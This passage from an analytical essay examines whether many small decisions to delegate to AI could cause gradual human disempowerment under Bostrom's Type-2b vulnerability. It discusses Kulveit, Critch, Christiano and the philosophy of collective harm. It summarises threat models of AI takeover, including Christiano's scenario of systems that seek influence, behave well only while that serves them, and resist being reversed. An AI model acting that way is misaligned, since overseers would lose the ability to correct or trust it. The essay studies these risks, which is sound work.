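But this reading doesn't make an AI race Type-2b. A 5 per cent chance of human extinction means about 400 million expected deaths, which isn't slight. And if each developer's risk were slight, a small number of developers could not make catastrophe very likely. For independent risks to combine to a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, each of five developers would have to run a risk of about 37 per cent, or each of twenty a risk of about 11 per cent.

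A developer could reach a 37 per cent risk of destroying civilization in small steps, for example by making 46 releases with a 1 per cent risk each. But Type-2b requires a great many actors who are individually insignificant, and a company that makes all 46 releases is significant on its own.

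## How could many separate decisions to rely on AI add up to a loss of human control?

Separate decisions to rely on AI could add up to a loss of human control if economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people to function. Each time AI replaces a person, one of these systems depends on people slightly less, and those who refuse to make the change lose out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. The process they describe involves far more actors than an AI race, and none of them has to knowingly risk a global catastrophe. But it would lead to a loss of control only if people failed to resist while they still could. In the milder version people stay rich, so it isn't obvious that the outcome would count as devastation.

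### Why institutions serve people

The economy, culture and the state keep serving people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. To function, they have to keep enough people alive, capable and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

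Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and she can pay for it because other people need her work. If AI did her work more cheaply, she would lose her income, and businesses would have less reason to care what she wanted.

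Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI could eventually do both, and displaced workers might then have no better job to move to. They might not see this coming. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified future in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task.

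Employers have reasons to replace workers with AI even if nobody wants to weaken human control. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Labour law and payroll taxes also make people more expensive to employ, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. Students who think AI will soon do a job are less likely to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to use AI.

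Cultural ideas have always needed human minds to spread. This limits how harmful they can be, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. A much more harmful idea could one day survive in the same way, even if it ruined the people who believed it.

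### A government that lives on AI profits

Government budgets are one example of how these changes could reinforce one another. Governments today need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical argument that this need led rulers to educate their subjects and give them political rights. They contrast this with "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

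Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, of which 80 billion comes from people's wages and spending and 20 billion from the profits of AI companies. A general strike that halved the revenue from wages and spending would cost the government 40 per cent of its total revenue. Twenty years later, automation has made the country much richer, and the government collects 200 billion a year, but only 10 billion of that comes from wages and spending. The same strike would now cost it 2.5 per cent. People would still have the right to strike, but striking would have lost most of its power to put pressure on the government.

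People who have lost their wages will probably ask the government to support them, and it can easily afford to. One remedy Kulveit and colleagues suggest is to tax AI revenue and share out the money. This would prevent poverty, but they describe it as shifting the burden, because people would protect their economic position by relying for their income on a government that depends less and less on them and so has less reason to serve them.

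The AI companies would meanwhile gain influence. A government would hesitate to restrict businesses that fund nearly everything it does, and those businesses could spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Voters who got much of their news and advice from AI systems might find it hard to organize against the arrangement or even notice it.

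The threat of force is normally the last check on a government. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats their families risks a coup. An automated security force would remove much of that risk, and better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore the results with little risk of a coup or mass protest.

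Oil states are only partial evidence for this. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, pay tax and serve in the army, so it doesn't show how a state would treat people it hardly needed. The damage might also be slow. In South Korea and Taiwan, according to Kulveit and colleagues, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies into democracies over about two generations. If states stopped depending on their citizens, they would have less reason to make such investments, but the harm might take just as long to develop, which would leave people time to respond.

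### Other routes to losing control

Several earlier accounts also describe a slow loss of control, but through different mechanisms. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano worried about the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Training by trial and error makes AI good at goals with quick, measurable results. A police force that used AI to lower reported crime might find that the easiest way is to discourage people from reporting crimes. At first people would notice and correct such failures. As the systems grew more complicated, though, people would need AI to make the corrections as well, and they would have to judge that AI by measurable results too.

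Christiano presents this as a likely outcome if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even without that failure, because an AI system that does exactly what a company's managers ask can still make the company less dependent on its workers.

The second half of Christiano's essay describes something closer to a conventional AI takeover. Some systems might learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that served them. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off many failures at once in a society too dependent on automation to recover. In this scenario, the many decisions to rely on AI make the catastrophe possible, but the AI systems' own behaviour causes it.

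In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch attributes the loss of human control mainly to competition. He imagines software that automates management so well that companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs no human input. For a time they sell people cheap and plentiful goods. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

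Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter ones give way or decline. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person will probably catch up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to stop one member.

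Critch offers two explanations of the disaster, which he considers compatible. The first, which is very close to Bostrom's definition of Type-2b, is that many agents destroyed humanity together and none was primarily responsible. The second is that competitive pressure gradually pushed people out. This second explanation better explains why fixing a single company would achieve so little, since a rival would soon take its place.

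Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk differs from all of these because it builds up from recognizable harms, such as manipulation and mass surveillance. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, nothing needs to go visibly wrong. Each new use of AI might be an improvement by the standards of the people who adopted it, which helps explain why they would adopt it but makes it harder to identify the damage each of them did.

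People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, the market could still favour them. Important work would then drift away from what people want even though a person had approved it, so requiring a human to be involved in every decision might not be enough to keep people in control.

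### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh for leaving out most of politics and including only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios largely watch as they lose influence, whereas major technological changes in the past have provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects opposition to AI to grow, partly because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organizing.

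A small invented model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that replacing people with AI directly costs them 10 per cent of their influence over each of the economy, culture and the state. For every point of influence they lose on average in the other two systems, they also lose *k* points in this one. The total loss in each system is then

*x* = 10 / (1 − *k*).

If the systems don't affect each other at all, *k* is 0 and people lose 10 per cent of their influence. If *k* is 0.5 they lose 20 per cent, and if it is 0.9 they lose all of it. Now suppose that people resist, and win back *r* points for every point they have lost. The formula becomes

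*x* = 10 / (1 − *k* + *r*).

With *k* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.4, the loss falls from 100 per cent back to 20 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues have good reasons to think that *k* is above zero, but influence is lost completely only if resistance is also weak.

They consider resistance only briefly, as Jedlička says. They ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate, and answer that companies profiting from automation would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. A country that did restrict AI could fall behind others economically and militarily. They also expect protest to lose its power as automation advances. In terms of the model, *r* would shrink as *x* grew, so resistance that would have succeeded early might fail later.

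The historical examples support both sides. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect, and the machines spread. But those workers' descendants could strike and vote, and they won much better conditions, partly because factories still needed them. If AI removed that need, later generations might not be able to win similar improvements.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss of control would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest by calling it global. The European Union has strong labour protections and stricter AI laws, China's government keeps tight control over its companies, and the United States regulates much less, so some countries are more likely to keep people in charge for longer. Whether they could do so indefinitely depends on how large an advantage other countries gained from relying on AI. A country might accept being 5 per cent poorer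 to keep human judges and civil servants, but it would be much less willing to accept an army that was certain to lose.

Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves just because they often have before, and he accepts that people could lose control permanently. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. His criticism suggests that a smooth loss of control is less likely, but it also raises the possibility of violent conflict over AI, which could itself be a disaster.

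### Wouldn't loyal AI systems warn their users?

If AI systems really served their users, it seems odd that they would help to ruin those users without saying anything. A loyal AI chief executive could warn its board that the company was heading for an outcome the directors would hate, and work with its counterparts at other companies to avoid it.

But a warning doesn't remove the competitive pressure to delegate. Suppose a board tells its AI chief executive to stop asking for approval because the meetings slow the company down. The AI warns that it will sometimes make choices the directors would have rejected. The directors tell it to go ahead anyway because their rivals have already stopped requiring approval. This could happen at every company even if all the boards wished that everyone would slow down and every AI gave honest advice.

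Loyal AI systems could try to negotiate a joint slowdown, and they might be better at it than people. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and tools that help groups bargain. But even a brilliant AI negotiator can do little for people with nothing to offer the other side, such as factory workers whose factory no longer needs them. Loyal AI would therefore help most if it became widely available while ordinary people still had some bargaining power.

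The objection is stronger against the most extreme outcomes. In Critch's story, the automated companies have owners, and loyal AI systems would presumably spend some of the profits on food and water for them. Everyone would starve only if the systems stopped serving their owners at some point. Even for everyone except the owners to starve, the owners would have to be remarkably indifferent. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership is not enough to preserve power when technology changes quickly, since England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats stayed comfortable for a long time afterwards, so their example is much better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could lose basic necessities.

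### Could people take back control?

A company can cancel its AI subscription and hire people again, so each decision to delegate looks reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly says that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to overrule the AI, realistic replacements for it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence is left.

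Human replacements for AI could disappear quite early. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis can switch back if it keeps training doctors. If hospitals everywhere stop training them, switching back could take a decade, and a hospital that tried it alone would treat fewer patients at higher cost in the meantime. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) fears a broader loss of skill, in which people who have stopped making decisions gradually get worse at critical thinking and even at caring for one another.

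The right to overrule AI could also become hard to use. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might build a collective system much more powerful than themselves, then find that they had no alternative to it and that it could stop them from undoing the change. By then, he said, AI systems would be doing almost everything and would not want people to reverse it. His argument is weaker if the systems are loyal to their users. Critch's third version of his story requires less opposition from the AI because many people have come to depend on the automated companies. The government can't shut the companies down without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them.

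*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose control in steps too subtle to notice until they had already given up their authority. It also says researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, a government and its critics could easily disagree about whether the process had begun.

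### Richer but powerless

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence on events. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs or lose their basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. | AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable. |
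| Culture | Human art flourishes on the margins, but AI produces most of what people read and watch. | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them against their own interests. |
| State | Public services improve and elections continue, but voters have little effect on policy. | The state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat. |

Bostrom measures devastation by deaths and lost economic output, and relative disempowerment would not reach his threshold for either. Absolute disempowerment could reach the threshold for deaths if enough people could no longer afford food. It might still not reach the threshold for lost output, because AI companies could keep expanding output while people starved. GDP is therefore a poor warning sign for both kinds of disempowerment.

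A prosperous society that had lost all its influence would also be hard to place on the scale that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) used in a report for Apollo Research. They compared twelve loss-of-control scenarios by how severe they were and how hard they would be to stop, using economic impact as a stand-in for both. They reserved the label "strict" loss of control for permanent and maximally severe outcomes such as extinction, and left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

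Relative disempowerment is more likely to fit the existential version of the hypothesis, where the test is whether humanity's future potential is permanently ruined. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be, since people could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends they had chosen. Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome, even if people survive and prosper. Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, which would seem to exclude a slow decline. Bostrom took a broader view in his 2002 list of existential risks, which, as Kulveit and colleagues note, included the gradual erosion of humanity's potential or core values.

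Another complication is that Bostrom's definition refers to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI. If AI systems had rich and valuable lives of their own, humans might lose control without ruining that potential. But if the systems had no experiences, the result could be what Bostrom has called a "Disneyland with no children", a spectacular civilization with nobody to enjoy it.

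### Is losing control always bad?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people disagree about whether losing human control would be undesirable. Most people already have almost no influence over the economy or their government, and many would be glad to let a wiser system run both if it treated them well. Human control has also included slavery and genocide, so it isn't an especially high standard. Christiano expects that people living through his scenario could reasonably disagree about whether the aims of AI systems were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Even Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

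Krook disagrees, though unusually, he assumes that AI would act in humanity's best interests. He argues that AI would make better decisions than people, so refusing its advice would come to seem irrational, and humanity would end up like an adult under legal guardianship. He thinks no benefit could make up for this, and explains why using the example of American slaveholders who defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy. He rejects their claim because he thinks people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy, however contented they look.

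The comparison with slavery is a good reason to distrust apparent contentment, but it doesn't settle the question for AI. Slaveholders used violence to exploit people for profit, while the AI Krook describes does not act for its own benefit, and people hand over their decisions willingly. One of his stated assumptions is that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, so a reader who would trade some autonomy for a longer and healthier life has no reason to accept his conclusion.

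A more practical worry is that comfortable people without power couldn't protect their comfort. If the economy and the state didn't need them, their good treatment would depend on laws and values they could no longer enforce. Relative disempowerment could then become absolute disempowerment after a change in policy, a war or a few decades of gradual change. This gives people a reason to fear losing control even if they don't value control for its own sake. The worry would be much smaller if they could still take back control.

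Permanent relative disempowerment might satisfy the existential version of the outcome clause, depending on how much human self-government is worth and what replaces it. Absolute disempowerment would satisfy the clause much more clearly, but the argument for it needs additional steps. No one has shown that either is "extremely likely", which Bostrom's hypothesis requires. Kulveit and colleagues claim only a "substantial risk". Critch is more pessimistic. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI.

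### More than a sum of decisions

Kulveit and colleagues' argument also differs from the simplest Type-2b case, in which each act adds a fixed amount of damage. In the invented model above, people lose 10 per cent of their influence over each system directly and the other 90 per cent because the systems weaken one another. A company that replaces its accountants may therefore do ten times as much harm as it would if the systems did not affect one another, and most of that harm would occur later and elsewhere.

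The argument can rely on feedback and still fit the Type-2b definition, since Bostrom's example of the runaway mob also depends on feedback. The definition requires a combined effect, which doesn't have to be a simple sum of individual effects.

The more serious difficulty is that some of the later steps are large decisions by powerful people. Thousands of companies might automate their offices, each with a negligible effect, but a government that automates its army removes a major check on its own power with a single decision. If it then uses that army to crush its citizens, the disaster looks more like Type-2a, because a powerful actor has both the means and an incentive to cause it. The earlier, smaller decisions would have made this possible by leaving the citizens with nothing the government needed.

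The scenario fits Type-2b best if no ruler seizes power and people lose influence only because ordinary choices add up. People are also most likely to remain comfortable in that version, which makes it the hardest to call a devastation.

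## Can a decision to delegate that does good on its own be "slightly damaging"?

A decision to delegate can be slightly damaging if it harms other people a little, even if it does the organization that makes it a lot of good. A decision that harms nobody, given what everyone else is doing, is harder to classify. Many such decisions together can still produce a disaster, because a loss can depend on how many organizations delegate without depending on any one of them. Bostrom's definition excludes these decisions if read strictly, but includes them if an act only has to contribute to the harm. On that looser reading, knowing that a decision is slightly damaging is much less useful for judging whether any particular organization should stop.

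Suppose a hospital starts using AI to read its scans. The AI finds more tumours than the radiologists did, and patients get their results sooner. A ministry that lets AI handle pension claims might make fewer mistakes and pay people faster. Decisions with benefits like these can still be slightly damaging, just as driving to work helps the driver but adds carbon dioxide to the air. It isn't clear, though, that the hospital's decision adds anything comparable. If people eventually lose control of their institutions in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear, the hospital's decision will be one of millions that led there, yet the outcome might have been the same if it had kept its radiologists.

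Bostrom's wording varies on this point. His definition requires a "slightly damaging" action, but in the sentence before it he describes an action that "contributes slightly" to a problem that becomes devastating as it builds up. An act can contribute without doing any damage, just as a vote can contribute to a landslide without affecting who wins.

### How harm can depend on numbers

Suppose 100 hospitals can each hand their scans to AI, and the total harm is 1,000 if they all do. The harm could grow in proportion to the number of hospitals that do so, if each one that lets its radiologists go removes the same small amount of human expertise. It could appear only past a threshold, if universities keep training radiologists until 60 hospitals have stopped hiring them and then close their courses. Or it could depend on pairs of hospitals, if a hospital whose AI fails can borrow radiologists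 from another hospital unless that one relies on AI too. The table assumes that every pair of hospitals that both rely on AI adds the same harm.

| How the harm arises | Added by the first hospital | Added by the 60th | Added by the 100th | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to numbers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Past a threshold of 60 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| From each pair of hospitals | 0 | 11.9 | 20 | 10 |

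The average is always 10 because the amounts the hospitals add, one after another, have to sum to the total. The philosopher Allan Gibbard made a similar point in 1971 about people who cheat on their use of gas, in a passage that Budolfson (2018) quotes in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. If the combined effect of the cheating is calamitous, at least one person must have made things worse by joining in. So if the decisions to delegate go on to cause a disaster, they can't all be harmless when they are made, but 99 out of 100 can be.

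The phrase "slightly damaging" fits easily only when damage grows in proportion to the number of acts. If the damage instead occurs at a threshold, one act does enormous damage and the rest do none.

### A hundred firms

Suppose each of 100 firms gains 2 by delegating some of its work to AI. If 60 or more delegate, all 100 share a loss of 1,000 equally, so each loses 10.

A firm with no idea what the others will do might think that every number of other delegators from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Its own decision tips the outcome only if exactly 59 others delegate, which has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected harm from its decision is therefore 10 to the whole group but only 0.1 to the firm itself. The firm gains 2 by delegating, so it delegates. Every other firm reasons the same way, so all 100 delegate, and together they gain 200 and lose 1,000.

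Given what each firm believes, its decision is slightly damaging, because the expected harm is five times the benefit but only 1 per cent of the total loss. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defends judging a choice by its expected effect when millions of people make the same choice. In his main example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that the farm raises and kills one more.

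Kagan then corrects an important detail. The number of crates the butcher orders depends on the total number of customers, not on anyone's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. Even the 50th customer, whose purchase set off the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have set it off instead.

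The same is true of the firms. Once all 100 have delegated, no single firm would have prevented the loss by holding back, not even the 60th to delegate. Preventing it would have required 41 firms to hold back together.

If a firm knows that 60 others are certain to delegate, its decision adds a gain of 2 and no harm. Kagan accepts this result. He imagines learning from a reliable phone call that the butcher will sell exactly 66 chickens to other people that day, and he agrees that buying a 67th would then do no harm, leaving aside any effect on what other people choose.

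### Why one firm is unlikely to tip the balance

Mark Budolfson, also a philosopher, objects that people usually know too much for a figure like 1 in 100 to be right. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that sales won't be exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a T-shirt on the number printed is close to zero. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers. For example, shops always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food, and this spare meat absorbs small changes in demand. Even a small buffer has this effect if people can rely on it being there.

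In the hundred-firm example, the chance can fall quickly. Suppose each of the other 99 firms decides independently and everyone knows how likely each is to delegate.

| Chance that each other firm delegates | Chance that exactly 59 others do | Expected harm from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 81 |
| 75% | 1 in 3,400 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 1 in 600 trillion | Almost zero |

At 75 per cent, the expected harm is much smaller than the gain of 2, so each decision to delegate does good on balance, even counting the risk to everyone else. The loss of 1,000 is still more than 99.9 per cent certain.

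Expected harm is an awkward measure of damage here, because the expected harm from each act can be smallest in the worlds that are most vulnerable. Bostrom's hypothesis is about worlds where devastation is extremely likely. If it is likely because far more people will act than are needed to cause it, each person's act adds almost nothing to the danger.

Delegation has buffers too. A worker who loses her job to AI may find another, in which case the government loses little tax revenue and still depends on her. An economy with plenty of other work could absorb many such changes. But these buffers can run out, after which each further replacement could do real harm.

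The philosopher Alastair Norcross, who made an argument like Kagan's about eating meat, has replied that objections like Budolfson's fail, and that even quite different estimates could support the same choices. With AI, the best reason to think the expected harm is more than negligible is that nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a firm is certain that all 99 others will delegate but doesn't know how many it takes to cause the loss. If every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it takes all 100 firms, so the expected harm from this firm's decision is again 10.

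That is still a strong assumption. Someone who thinks people would lose control either quite early or not at all would put the chance much lower. Budolfson could also fairly say that ignorance doesn't make every number equally likely.

### Can every act be harmless?

In the hundred-firm example, the loss occurs at a definite point. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case that seems to have no such point. A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on a different victim. Now each presses a button that increases the current in all thousand victims' machines by too little for anyone to feel. The victims suffer as much as they did before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

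Kagan argues that at least one button press must make a difference the victim can feel. Suppose the victim says he is not in pain when the current is off. If he can't feel the difference any single press makes, he must say the same after the first press, after the second, and so on. He would then still say he is not in pain after a thousand presses, when he is in agony. On this argument, the torture is another case with a threshold, or more likely several.

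The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), she holds that in some cases an act has no chance of making a difference. One possible reason to doubt Kagan's proof is that "in pain" may be too vague to become true at one particular press. A victim asked whether they are in pain might hesitate, or answer differently each time.

Human control is at least as vague as pain. People clearly control a country where they make every official decision, and clearly don't control one where AI makes them all and nobody can overrule it. There may be no single decision to delegate that ends human control, in which case it makes little sense to ask how likely a particular ministry's decision is to be the one that does. But if control comes in degrees, each decision to delegate might reduce it very slightly, and would then be slightly damaging in the ordinary sense after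 all.

Nefsky's own solution is to reject the assumption that an act is useless if it makes no difference. Many people who vote in a national election think they are helping their candidate to win, and she conjectures that most of them don't imagine that their one vote will decide the result. She thinks they are right that they are helping. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome as long as the outcome could happen because enough people act and could fail to happen because too few do.

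On Nefsky's account, each of the hundred firms that delegates helps to cause the loss as long as it is still open whether 60 will delegate. Her account therefore covers the case in which each other firm has a 75 per cent chance of delegating, where the expected harm was only 0.3. But once 60 others are certain to delegate, one more is superfluous on her account too. Because she is looking for a reason to act rather than an amount of harm, her account also doesn't establish whether a contribution is slight.

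### Passing the pressure on

A decision to delegate can also do harm by changing what other people choose. Kagan sets this effect aside in the chicken example but says it may be decisive. In the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each firm that delegates makes it more expensive for its rivals not to. Unlike a firm that emits a pollutant, a firm that delegates gives others an incentive to do the same.

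This pressure can turn a safe situation into a disaster. Suppose the hundred firms decide one at a time and can see how many others have delegated. The first 59 delegate. The next firm would gain 2 but lose 10 as its share of the loss, so it doesn't delegate, and neither does any firm after it. The 59 firms keep their gains and nobody suffers a loss.

Now suppose that a firm that hasn't delegated also loses 0.2 for every rival that has, because it must cut its prices to compete. When 59 rivals have delegated, a firm that holds out loses 11.8. If it delegates, it gains 2 and loses 10, for a net loss of 8. It therefore delegates, even though it knows this will trigger the loss of 10 for every firm. Whatever the others do, each firm now does better by delegating, so they all delegate and end up 8 worse off than if none of them had.

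In this example, the first 59 decisions did no direct damage. Even the price cuts weren't a loss to society, since customers gained what the firms gave up. But together those decisions took away the next firm's reason to stop. It seems reasonable to count this as a kind of damage, though only because delegation beyond that point is harmful. If more delegation were harmless, the same pressure would be ordinary competition that benefits customers.

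The safe stopping point was fragile even without the pressure, because it depended on the firms bearing the whole loss. If they shared the loss of 1,000 equally with more than 400 outsiders, each firm's share would be less than 2, and the 60th firm would go ahead anyway. A loss of control over a whole society would fall on billions of people, so a firm's own share would hardly deter it.

Kulveit and colleagues give a theoretical argument for competitive pressure but don't measure its strength, which probably varies a lot. A software company can lose its customers within months, whereas a pensions ministry has no direct competitor and may feel pressure mainly from its budget. Pressure can also discourage delegation. If a bank's AI makes an expensive mistake, rival banks may decide to keep more people, and their customers may prefer that. And if enough firms are already certain to delegate,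 pushing one more to join them adds nothing to the loss.

### Three ways to repair the definition

The simplest repair is to call an act slightly damaging if it slightly raises the expected loss, including any loss it causes by putting pressure on others. This fits well with treating a slight risk as slight damage. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that a similar approach, probabilistic risk assessment, deals better than Parfit's with supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people.

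The drawback is that the classification then depends on what people know, which a definition of vulnerability shouldn't do. If the hundred firms are unsure whether the others will delegate, each decision does an expected harm of 10 and the case is Type-2b. If they are all certain to delegate and everyone knows that 60 is enough to cause the disaster, no decision does any expected harm and the case is no longer Type-2b, although the disaster is now guaranteed.

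Another repair is to count an act as damaging if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Parfit proposed a principle like this to explain why the torturers act wrongly. Bostrom's definition requires only that an act be damaging, not that anyone be to blame for it. But it is hard to say which acts belong to the set. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why a torturer can't reply that his act makes no difference and is therefore not one of the acts that do the harm. She notes that Parfit tried to specify which acts belong, but later admitted that his further principles excluded the acts he wanted to include.

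Giving each member an equal share of the harm doesn't solve this. Kagan mentions a case where five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person could justify joining the other four instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. Gruber, in *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and Difficulties for the Participation-Adjusted Utility Solution*, also thinks dividing a group's harm among its members can't be made to work.

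A better test might be whether some group of firms could have avoided the loss by holding back together, but not without the firm in question. If so, that firm's decision belongs to the harmful set. Any 41 of the hundred firms form such a group, so every firm's decision belongs. A firm that only used AI to check its spelling wouldn't belong if this did nothing to bring the loss closer, because any group that could prevent the loss with that firm could also prevent it without that firm.

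This test doesn't depend on what the firms know, and it still works when the disaster is certain. But like counting everyone who works for or pays an AI company, it can include too many people. If enough taxpayers together refused to pay for nuclear weapons, they could prevent a nuclear war, so the definition would need its other clauses to exclude them.

The most drastic repair is to drop the requirement that each act be harmful and ask only whether a great many actors have incentives to do things whose combined effect is devastation. The hospital and the ministry would then pose no problem. But without a stated link between each act and the outcome, the definition would need some other way to exclude people who merely happened to be doing something popular at the time. It would also lose the word "slightly", which helps to exclude a ruler who could cause the disaster alone. Any sensible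 way of restoring these limits would probably closely resemble the group test.

The best of the three readings therefore seems to be that a decision is "slightly damaging" if it belongs to a harmful set of decisions. This is also the closest reading to Bostrom's phrase "contributes slightly". It means that a hospital's decision to delegate can be part of a Type-2b vulnerability even if it saves lives and harms nobody.

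The label would then be a poor guide to what the hospital should do. In the hundred-firm example without competitive pressure, the best result is for exactly 59 firms to delegate, for a total gain of 118, while a ban on delegation would gain them nothing. To get that result, though, the firms would have to know where the threshold was and agree on which 41 would not delegate.

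## How much control has been handed to AI systems, and can it be measured?

There is no accepted measure of how much control people have handed to AI systems. The available figures show AI doing a fast-growing share of the work in software and AI research, and experienced users approving fewer of its steps in advance. They are much weaker evidence of whether people could take the work back. The most detailed figures come from one company, Anthropic, which sells the AI whose use it measures.

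### What a measure would need

A useful measure would cover which decisions AI systems make, how much those decisions matter, how freely the systems act, and whether people could go back to making the decisions themselves. A spam filter makes millions of decisions with almost no supervision, but each one matters little and anyone can switch the filter off. An AI system that ran a country's electricity grid might make fewer decisions, yet people would depend on it far more, especially if nobody still knew how to run the grid without it.

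Stix and colleagues offer part of a template for measuring delegation. They judge how much damage an AI system could do by looking at where people use it, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. For example, a hospital's AI might be connected to the machine that dispenses drugs but need a doctor's approval to change a dose. Outsiders can check facts like these more easily than how a system would behave under pressure. Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and authority to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. A society could reach that state without any accidents, so counting accidents would be a poor way to track it.

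Reversibility is harder to define because it can apply to a single action or to an ongoing arrangement. A company can't unsend an email that AI has sent, but it can stop letting AI send its emails. Conversely, a programmer can undo any single change to software, but a company that has laid off its programmers may be unable to maintain its software without AI. Most of the data on reversibility concern actions, but the worry about disempowerment is mainly about arrangements that people can't reverse.

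### Capability, adoption, automation and control

A bank's loan decisions illustrate the difference between capability, adoption, automation and control. Capability is how well an AI could judge the applications if the bank let it. Adoption is whether the bank uses AI at all, and automation is how much of the work AI does. Control depends on whether a loan officer still makes the decision or could overrule the AI, and on whether the bank could manage without the AI.

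AI systems' capability and the control people hand to them can change separately. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research when it has the code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. That was a large gain in capability, but running the test did not hand any control to AI systems.

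People often confuse the four. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces a claim that 80 per cent of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", meaning AI systems that can act as well as answer questions. The true figure was for code rather than engineers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

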